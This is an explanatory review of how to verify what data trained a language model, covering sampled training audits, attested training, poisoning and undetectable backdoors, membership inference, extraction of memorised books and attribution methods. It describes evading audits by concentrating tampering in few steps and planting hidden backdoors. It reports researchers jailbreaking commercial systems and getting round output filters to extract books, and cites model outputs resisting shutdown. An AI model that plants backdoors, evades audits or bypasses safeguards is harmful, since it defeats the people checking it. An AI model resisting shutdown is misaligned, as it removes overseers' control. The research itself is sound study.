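The protection a 1% check gives depends on how many training steps the trainer tampers with. If auditors check a random fraction *p* of the steps and the trainer has tampered with *m* steps, the chance of catching at least one tampered step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *p* at 1%, the chance is over 99% for 500 tampered steps but only about 5% for five. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma caught nearly all insertions of extra text large enough to poison the model, but they spread the insertions evenly through the run. A trainer who packed the extra text into a few steps would be harder to catch, although the text's effect on the model might also fade more easily.

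A more basic weakness is that the software doing the checks runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the part that signs the records and assume that the trainer cannot copy, forge or modify it. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they give, but it seems optimistic when the trainer is a company with a lot of money at stake.

### Attested training

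Attested training relies on hardware to record which code and data produced a model's weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. When the training program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program then adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Anyone who has the published code, data and weights can compute the same hashes and compare them with those in the signed report.

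The check requires no retraining. Xia and colleagues describe trusted execution environments as fast, but Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. These limits may soon matter less because NVIDIA has added similar protection to its GPUs.

An outsider who accepts the report no longer has to trust the developer, but she must trust the chip maker and believe that nobody has broken into the protected part of the chip. This is probably an improvement for the novelist, since NVIDIA has little reason to lie about her book. It is less satisfactory for an international agreement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs and that governments may not want to depend on them.

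### Why a verified match would not show that a model is harmless

Even if one of these methods proves that a model's weights came from the published data, the data itself may be bad. In data poisoning, someone adds text to the training data to make the model learn something harmful. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an airline's assistant might answer normally for years and then give away refunds to anyone who used a particular odd phrase.

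A few poisoned documents can be enough for this, and Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that the harmful text need not appear word for word in the data. OPEN-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents. Reading one per second without a break would take more than ten years, and the reader might not recognise the poisoned ones. Even if she found one, she couldn't easily prove who was responsible, because an outsider could have planted it on a website before the developer collected it.

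Examining the weights may not help either. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. One version of the proof applies to any kind of classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, but it hides the backdoor only from people who cannot see the weights. Another version hides it even from someone who has both the weights and the training data. This version covers simple networks that learn from a fixed layer of random features, and it assumes that no efficient program can solve a certain mathematical problem related to cryptography. If that assumption is true, no general method can efficiently find every backdoor in every network, but the proof does not show that a backdoor can be hidden this way in a large language model.

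In this stronger version, the trainer uses honest data and the correct procedure, and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. Checking the data and the code would not be enough, but checking the randomness as well would block this particular trick. OPEN-1B comes close to allowing that check, because all of its random numbers follow from the published seed, 42. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could go further by committing to a dataset and then using a public source of random numbers to determine which documents to use and in what order. Someone who wanted to poison the model would then probably have to add more documents, which would make them easier to find.

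*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a trainer can always plant an undetectable backdoor that leaks the training data to people who know how to use it, so inspecting the model alone cannot confirm that it protects privacy. However, Zingg and colleagues cite a proof that a protective layer around a model can remove some backdoors without anyone detecting them first.

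A verified match would still rule out backdoors from undisclosed data, and whatever researchers found, or failed to find, in the published data would apply to the actual model.

### Whether the risk of exposure keeps developers honest

Some people reply that developers who publish everything have good reason to be honest even if outsiders can check only parts of it. Outsiders can search the data, look for anomalies in the weights, and retrain short stretches of the run to see whether they get roughly the published result. A model also temporarily fits text especially well just after training on it, so if a developer publishes checkpoints, outsiders can test whether each one shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. Liu and Sharma found that this last test is reasonably fast but cannot reliably detect added data.

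Zingg and colleagues doubt that the risk of exposure is much of a deterrent when detection is unlikely. A software company that distributes a program different from its published code can expect someone to rebuild the program from that code and notice the difference. A model developer does not currently face that risk, and users who assume otherwise may trust an open model more than they should.

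Both sides are partly right, because a developer's risk of being caught depends on how much data it hides. A developer who secretly added a million books would need many employees to keep quiet, and the model might reproduce passages that appear nowhere in the published data. A developer who added a few poisoned documents would run very little risk. If the novelist is worried about large-scale copying, an open dataset that does not contain her book should therefore give her some reassurance, but it should give much less to an airline worried about a backdoor.

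## Finding whether a text was in the training data

A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in a model's training data can search the data if the developer has published it. Otherwise she has to look for traces of the book in the model's behaviour, which are much harder to interpret.

### Searching open data

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools use an index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, built by Ai2, the developer of OLMo. The tool takes an answer from an OLMo model, finds the stretches that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows documents that contain them. The underlying index also works as an ordinary search engine, so the novelist could look up a sentence from her book.

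The index is a suffix array. To build one, software lists every position in the training text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "the ship left the port and the ship sank slowly". Its ten words give ten starting positions, which sort like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the ship sank slowly |
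| 2 | 3 | left the port and the ship sank slowly |
| 3 | 5 | port and the ship sank slowly |
| 4 | 9 | sank slowly |
| 5 | 2 | ship left the port and the ship sank slowly |
| 6 | 8 | ship sank slowly |
| 7 | 10 | slowly |
| 8 | 4 | the port and the ship sank slowly |
| 9 | 1 | the ship left the port and the ship sank slowly |
| 10 | 7 | the ship sank slowly |

Suppose a model writes "the ship sank near the port". The software finds where this sentence would go in the sorted list, which is between rows 9 and 10. Sorting puts texts with the same beginning next to each other, so the longest match from the first word must be in one of these two rows. Row 9 shares "the ship" with the sentence, and row 10 shares "the ship sank", which is the longest match.

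The software repeats the search from each later word. The longest match starting at "ship" is "ship sank", and the longest starting at "sank" is just "sank". No match starts at "near". The longest match starting at the second "the" is "the port", and the longest starting at "port" is "port". The software then discards every match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves the maximal spans, "the ship sank" and "the port". OLMoTrace works with tokens instead of words, and its spans can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.

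Finding a place in a sorted list is quick, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining rows. The training data of OLMo 2 32B contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and about 40 comparisons are enough to find a place in it.

Many of the spans are uninformative, such as "the port". To remove these, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. These spans tend to be long or contain rare words. OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents for each span, merges spans that overlap, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores documents higher when they share distinctive words with the question and the answer.

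In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 37% of the top documents scored below 2, meaning they were on another topic, too general or too thin to judge. A human expert had rated results from an earlier version, and GPT-4o's ratings of the same results mostly agreed.

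Building such an index takes a lot of computing time and storage. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report that the one for OLMo 3's pretraining data took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and fills 52 terabytes. They also had to write their own version of the search software, because Ai2 had released only part of the code. The method is very reliable for finding exact wording. When they tested it on 360 passages from three training corpora, it found all 360 and identified the source document for 357. The other three passages occurred in more documents than the software retrieves.

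### What exact matching misses

A small change in wording can defeat an exact search. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this on computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and had each search tool look for the original. Programmers and language models often rename variables when they adapt code, which doesn't change what the code does.

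A search scored 1 if the correct source came first in the results, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace averaged 44.3% and the researchers' method averaged 89.6%. Each renamed variable interrupts the match OLMoTrace looks for, and the short spans that remain also occur in many other programs. The researchers' method doesn't need an unbroken match. It uses a neural network to find the 100 most similar pieces of code, then ranks them by how many short strings they share with the fragment. On fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, OLMoTrace did better, averaging 26.1% against 10.5%.

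The comparison seems to favour the new method slightly, because its average includes fragments with no renaming. That probably explains little of the gap, because in a separate test the method lost only four points when the chance of renaming each eligible word rose from 10% to 60%.

A search for exact matches can miss prose that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Newer search tools such as *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allow for substituted, inserted and deleted words, though they would presumably still miss a thorough paraphrase.

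### Why a match does not show a cause

Even an exact match shows only that the words are in the training data. OLMo once wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace displayed ten training documents that contained the phrase. The model could have learned the fact from other documents with different wording, and it might have written the same sentence if it had been trained without those ten. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. Estimating which documents influenced an answer requires other methods.

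Matches are easy to over-interpret, as a study of moral reasoning in six languages illustrates. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to 26,382 English answers by OLMo 2 32B to moral questions. About 3.1% of the tokens lay in matching spans, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Of these tokens, about 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in its decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training data rather than copying moral verdicts from it.

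This conclusion may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The decision is usually the shortest part of an answer, so it can contain only a few copied tokens however the model reached it, and the study does not mention adjusting for length. Because the method discards the most ordinary matches, the 3.1% also leaves out much of the wording that the answers share with the training data. A model could also learn a moral rule from a document without repeating any of the document's phrases in its answer. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data to almost the same extent, which is somewhat better evidence because it suggests that the model did not get its correct answers by copying more.

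### Testing for membership in closed data

If the training data is not public, the novelist can try membership inference, which is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text.

The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text. Pretraining reduces the model's error on each token of the training data, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The error on a text should therefore be lower if the text was included. The tester averages the error over the whole text to get the loss, and concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold.

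However, some texts are easier to predict than others. A model may have a low loss on a standard copyright notice even if that copy was not in its training data, and a high loss on an experimental novel that was in the data.

Testers can correct for this with reference models. They train many models similar to the target on random halves of a large collection, so the novel is in the training data of about half of them. Suppose the loss on the novel is usually around 2.9 for the models trained on it and around 3.1 for the rest. If the target's loss is 2.92, the target was probably trained on the novel too. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, makes this comparison by dividing the probability of the target's loss among models trained on the text by its probability among the other models. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the target's training data.

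Every such test makes mistakes. Its true positive rate is the share of texts in the training data that it identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test would wrongly flag about 50 out of 1,000 novels that the developer had not used. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but misses more of the novels that the developer did use. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

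Membership inference has proved difficult on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They tested LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each trained in a single pass on an amount of text suited to its size. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, not much better than guessing. Using 256 reference models barely helped.

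Repetition made training texts easier to detect. Training a model with 44 million weights twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The models tested are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to leading models, but hardly anyone could afford to train 128 reference versions of a leading model to find out. Cheaper tests without reference models often do no better than guessing.

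Zingg and colleagues similarly report in their review that membership inference is generally weak against foundation models and stronger against fine-tuned ones. A likely reason is that developers often fine-tune on a small dataset and go through it several times. Surprisingly, attacks on open-weight models are only marginally stronger than attacks on closed ones.

Some studies have reported much better results, with an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as included in the training data and later texts as excluded. But newer texts mention recent events and products, so a test could separate the two groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Hayes and colleagues note that when researchers draw both groups from the same collection, the same kinds of test often do barely better than guessing.

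This makes it hard to establish a false positive rate for a closed model. The novelist would need to try the test on books that resemble hers and are certainly not in the training data. Only the developer knows which older books were left out, and books published after the training cutoff are newer than hers. *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, 2024) discusses this problem.

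### Memorised text as evidence

The novelist would have much better evidence if the model produced several pages of her book almost word for word. Coincidence would not be a serious explanation, so the text must have been in the training data, unless she was using a chatbot that had found it by searching the web. Getting a model to reproduce training text is called extraction.

Long passages are good evidence because a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance. Even if it gave every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of 50 correct tokens in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability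 was at least 0.1%.

The researchers checked that threshold by running the same test on books published after the models were trained. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. Among roughly 62,000 passages, the most probable of the rest had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold. False alarms therefore seem very unlikely with this method.

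Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91%. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular book, which matters because copyright cases usually concern particular books.

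Commercial systems also contain memorised books, even though their developers try to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered these shares of the same Harry Potter book:

| System | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
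| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

These figures count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They can't be used to rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one, partly to avoid filters on the output. They also had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak, though Gemini sometimes blocked copyrighted text until the researchers found a way around this. Most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, though the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 still came to about 3,200 words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the systems' training cutoffs, and could not get any of the four to continue it correctly.

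People are unlikely to come across such passages by accident. Barmina and colleagues gave three fully open models sentences that did not occur in their training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of 50 or more tokens from a training document. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the share was between 0.14% and 0.52%. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models often repeated at least as much training text as they did after an opening, but most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. The novelist would probably learn little from ordinary conversations with a model, whether or not her book was in its data.

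A recovered passage also doesn't show where the passage came from or that the developer had the whole book. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract text from it that appears at four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere.

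Reproducing a book's plot is weaker evidence still, because a model could learn the plot from reviews and fan sites. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with characters and events from *A Game of Thrones*, but none of its text matched the book closely enough for Ahmed and colleagues to count it.

### Why absence is harder to show

Failing to extract a book is very weak evidence that the book was not in the training data. Books3, which Meta used to train Llama, includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from any model they tested. They could also extract hardly any of the Harry Potter book from Pythia 12B, although that model was also trained on Books3.

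A model's refusal to continue a text doesn't show whether the text was in its training data. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, but Ahmed and colleagues found that starting from other chapters could reveal more memorised text.

Trying both extraction and membership inference may help. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two methods' success, so one may detect a text that the other misses. But if both fail, the novelist can't conclude much, because a membership test that is only slightly better than guessing also gives low scores to many texts that were in the training data.

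Open data provides better evidence that a text is absent. If the novelist searches for a dozen distinctive sentences from different chapters and finds none of them, the published data probably does not contain her book in its original wording. It could still contain a translation, a detailed summary or a badly scanned copy, and the search does not cover data that the developer used but did not publish. With a closed model, only the developer can run the search, and she has to trust the result it reports.

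## Estimating which training examples shaped an answer

Training data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular output, instead of searching for text that matches the output.

Researchers usually define a training example's influence as how much the model's output would change if the developer had left the example out and trained the model in the same way on everything else. To express this change as a number, they often use the loss on the answer, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. Suppose an airline's help-desk model writes that the airline gives no refunds after 30 days. A forum post in the training data had a large influence on this sentence if the model would have given the sentence a much lower probability without the post.

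The obvious way to measure each training example's influence is to retrain the model without it. A run like OPEN-1B's takes about 26 days, so repeating it for each of the 332 million documents would take about 24 million years on the same GPUs. Practical methods therefore estimate the result of retraining.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. They estimate how the result of training changes when one example is given slightly more or less weight, then extrapolate to predict the effect of removing it.

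Suppose a model has a single parameter, *θ*, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on an example *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)², so the average loss is lowest at the mean, 3. If the 6 gets a small extra weight *ε* in the average, the best value of *θ* becomes (3 + 6*ε*)/(1 + *ε*). Near *ε* = 0, this value rises by 3 per unit of *ε*. Each number normally has a weight of one third, so leaving out the 6 means setting *ε* to −⅓. The influence estimate of the best *θ* without the 6 is therefore 3 − 3 × ⅓ = 2, while the true value is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

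The estimate is off because it treats a curved relationship as a straight line. Each number pulls the answer towards itself, so removing the 6 lets the 1 and the 2 move the answer further than the straight line predicts. In this example, the estimate divides the missing number's pull by *n*, the number of examples, when it should divide by *n* − 1. With a million examples the error would be negligible, but it can become serious if someone removes a large share of the data at once.

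The same reasoning works for a model with billions of weights. Let *L* be the average loss on the training data, and let ℓ(*z*) be the loss on one example *z*. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each weight increases.

1. Training ideally ends where the average loss cannot fall any further, so ∇*L* = 0.
2. If example *z* gets an extra weight *ε*, the new best weights satisfy ∇*L* + *ε*∇ℓ(*z*) = 0.
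3. For a small *ε*, the new ∇*L* is roughly *H* times the change in the weights. *H* is the Hessian, a table of how each entry in the gradient changes when each weight changes. The weights therefore change by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*).
4. Let *M* be the output that needs explaining. Multiplying its gradient by the change in the weights gives the change in *M*, and dividing by *ε* gives the influence:

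influence of *z* on *M* = −∇*M*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, ∇ℓ(*z*), shows which weights the example tends to change and in which direction. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, adjusts the size of each change, so that weights move little if a small change would sharply raise the loss on other examples and further if that loss is nearly flat. The test gradient, ∇*M*, measures how much changing those weights affects the answer. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. If *M* is the loss on the answer, a negative influence means the example made the answer more likely.

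In the example with three numbers, the training gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, and the test gradient is also 1 because the output is *θ* itself. The influence is 3, which matches the slope found earlier.

### Fitting the calculation to a language model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this formula performs poorly on neural networks. Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so the first step of the derivation is usually false. The Hessian may also have no usable inverse, because the loss barely changes in some directions and dividing by a number close to zero gives enormous, unstable results.

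Researchers now usually solve a modified problem. They look for weights that reflect the extra emphasis on one example but stay close to the original weights and keep the predictions on the training data much the same. The solution has the same form, with *G* + *λI* in place of *H*. *G* is a related measure of curvature that can't be negative, and adding a positive number *λ* to each diagonal entry guarantees that an inverse exists.

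This repairs the mathematics, but the score now describes how the finished model would respond to a small change in the example's weight, which is not quite the same as what would have happened if the example had never been in the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. They checked their estimates against the modified problem, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training.

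Another obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has a billion rows and columns for a model with a billion weights. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers and approximates the curvature within each layer using two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs then needs about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. EK-FAC is a more accurate version of K-FAC.

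Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed this way had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but otherwise had little to do with it; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, they included a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another in which a man is dying of thirst in a desert.

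These results suggest that larger models learn more from themes and less from matching words. They are weaker evidence about the influence of the two passages, because nobody retrained the large model without those passages. Grosse and colleagues could also search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed passages with more influence. They found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which counts against a very abstract kind of learning.

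The calculation also needs a gradient for every training example it considers, and each gradient of a 7-billion-weight model contains 7 billion numbers. Gradient projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Comparing examples depends mainly on dot products, which measure how much two gradients point in the same direction, and random projection roughly preserves these dot products. Software can store the short lists and reuse them for each new question.

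These savings let *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) run several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion weights using four GPUs. However, it scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in all. OLMo 2 32B's training data has more than 17 million times as many. The main obstacle is therefore now the size of the training data rather than the size of the model.

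### Following the training run

Some methods avoid the Hessian by following the model through training. Each training step moves the weights a short distance, scaled by the learning rate *η*, against the gradient of the current examples. A step on example *z* therefore changes the loss on the answer by about −*η* times the dot product of ∇*M* and ∇ℓ(*z*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* made the answer more likely. TracIn adds up these effects over several checkpoints. It needs no matrix inversion, but it misses changes between checkpoints.

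More elaborate methods trace an example's effect from the training step that used it through every later step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of these methods by retraining models with one example removed from one step and everything else unchanged, then comparing the real effects with the estimates. It measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

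Deng and colleagues found a large error with a simple cause. Earlier methods assumed that training used a basic algorithm called SGD. Developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each weight separately. A formula that takes AdamW into account did much better:

| Model and training text | Learning rate | Correlation if the formula assumes SGD | Correlation if it follows AdamW |
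|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error comes mostly from approximating curves with straight lines at each step. It grows with the learning rate, because a curve strays further from its straight-line approximation over a longer step, and with the number of steps left in the run, because the errors accumulate.

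This makes accurate attribution much easier for a short fine-tuning run than for pretraining. Liu and colleagues tested dattri-LLM on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned for only 16 steps (512 passages in batches of 32), and obtained a correlation of 0.845. OPEN-1B's pretraining took 80,957 steps, and I would not expect a correlation close to 0.845 for a run of that length.

### Learning from subsets of the data

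Another approach, called datamodels, involves training many models on random subsets of the data and recording the probability each assigns to the answer. Researchers then fit a linear regression that predicts this probability from which examples each subset contained. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence, which is positive if models trained on that example tend to assign the answer a higher probability. TRAK needs fewer models because it approximates each trained model with a linear one, projects the gradients and averages the results over a few models.

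The usual test of attribution scores, the linear datamodelling score (LDS), also uses subsets of the training data. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets and predict its output for each one by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so a perfect score is 1.

STRIDE, a method from Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), works rather like group testing in medicine. If only a few people in a large population are infected, a laboratory can mix samples into overlapping groups and infer who is infected from which groups test positive, using far fewer tests than there are people. In their largest setting, the researchers assigned 11.4 million training examples to 1,000 overlapping groups. They calculate that if only about 50 examples matter to an answer, on the order of 600 groups should be enough to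 find them.

In symbols, *y* is the list of effects that the groups have on the answer, *w* is the unknown influence of each example, and *A* is a table of ones and zeros that records which examples are in which group. STRIDE looks for a *w* that roughly satisfies *y* = *Aw* and has few large entries. For each group, it learns a small adjustment, computed from the model's activations, that is meant to imitate the effect of training on that group without retraining the model. For a new question, it applies each adjustment in turn and measures how the loss on the answer changes.

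Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, which they had pretrained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. For the largest model, STRIDE took about 10 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 116 hours for the closest competing method, AirRep. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, the highest of any method they tried.

For the largest model, STRIDE scored 0.167, while GTE, a general tool for measuring how similar two texts are, scored 0.128 without using the model. These scores are low. An ordinary correlation of 0.17 would account for about 3% of the variation in the real outputs. STRIDE's results also varied widely between questions. Dagli and colleagues have considerably reduced the computation that pretraining attribution needs, but a user who asks about one particular answer should not put much trust in the list of documents the method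 returns.

It can be easy to read too much into such a list. In one example from the STRIDE paper, OLMo 2 7B was given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will" and continued defiantly. STRIDE traced the continuation to advice for federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. That document may have affected the answer, or it may have ranked highly only because of the word "shutdown".

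### How far the methods agree

The methods' individual weaknesses would matter less if they all gave similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets, then compared how the methods scored 1,000 random documents in each case.

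Rankings from different families of methods agreed poorly. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings, for example, was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, in which they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embeddings, neither of which uses the model under study.

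Disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong, and a good gradient method should sometimes disagree with word overlap. But if a court ordered a developer to pay authors in proportion to their influence, the novelist and the developer could each hire an expert, choose the method that suited them and get very different figures. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method this way.

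In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that attribution scores could be informative even when computed on an untrained model. This is useful for anyone who wants to choose data before an expensive training run. It also suggests that the scores partly measure similarity between examples, since an untrained model has learned nothing from any of them.

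Zhang and colleagues also point out a weakness in the LDS. It tests predictions against many retrained models, so it can't measure how well a method explains one particular set of weights. This limits its use for the passenger who wants to know why this help desk refused her refund, since her question is about one set of weights.

She could not run most of these methods anyway, because they normally need the training data, the weights and the model's design. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing a closed model with a proxy they trained on the same data. This worked fairly well if the proxy had the same general architecture, even if its size differed. Proxies with a different architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the target's answers. All of these experiments assumed full access to the training data, which she does not have.

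### Checking a group of examples by retraining

The most convincing evidence that influence scores measure something real comes from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how a small model learns grammatical rules from sentences that do not directly demonstrate them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a model with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each copy from a different random start.

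The researchers tested the model on 15 rules by checking whether it preferred a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. In one pair, adults who left Victoria either "noticed themselves" or "noticed herself". For each rule, they ranked every training sentence with influence functions and set aside the sentences that directly demonstrated the rule. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

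Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 rules and in all five copies, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that only shared words with the test questions lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each rule, since removing one rule's influential sentences lowered accuracy on another rule by a median of only 0.3 points.

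The experiment required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, for a model hundreds of times smaller than those in common use. It shows that influence functions can find a group of sentences that matters, but not that any one of the 60,000 sentences matters or that the scores predict how large an effect removing sentences will have, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

### When no single source exists

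Better approximations could fix many of the problems described so far. But an answer may have no particular source in the training data, and this harder problem would remain even if retraining took no compute and gave exact results.

Defining influence by leaving out one training example at a time can mislead, even when the influence is calculated exactly. Suppose two identical web pages state that an airline charges $50 to change a ticket, and either page is enough for a model to learn the fee. Leaving out one page changes nothing because the model learns the fee from the other, so each page has an influence of zero. Yet the model would not know the fee if both were missing.

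Data Shapley, a method based on game theory, can avoid this result by defining an example's influence as how much it helps when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the examples. With two copies of a page, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. This rule divides credit in a way that seems fairer, but it doesn't show which page the model "really" used. With 10,000 copies, each would get one ten-thousandth of the credit, which explains very little.

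Many answers also draw on documents that each contribute a little. Grosse and colleagues found that some passages had far more influence than others, but that the total influence was spread over many passages. They concluded that models do not typically produce their answers by memorising a few passages. Similarly, in the grammar study, sentences that directly demonstrated a rule made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential, and usually much less. The rest included sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which a reader would be unlikely to identify as a source of the model's grammar.

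STRIDE seems to assume the opposite, since it relies on only a small fraction of the examples having much influence. Dagli and colleagues report that this holds in several datasets. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because 1% of 11.4 million examples is still 114,000. But STRIDE's calculation works well only when there are dozens or so of influential examples, and its solver favours short lists, so a short list from STRIDE is weak evidence that few documents mattered.

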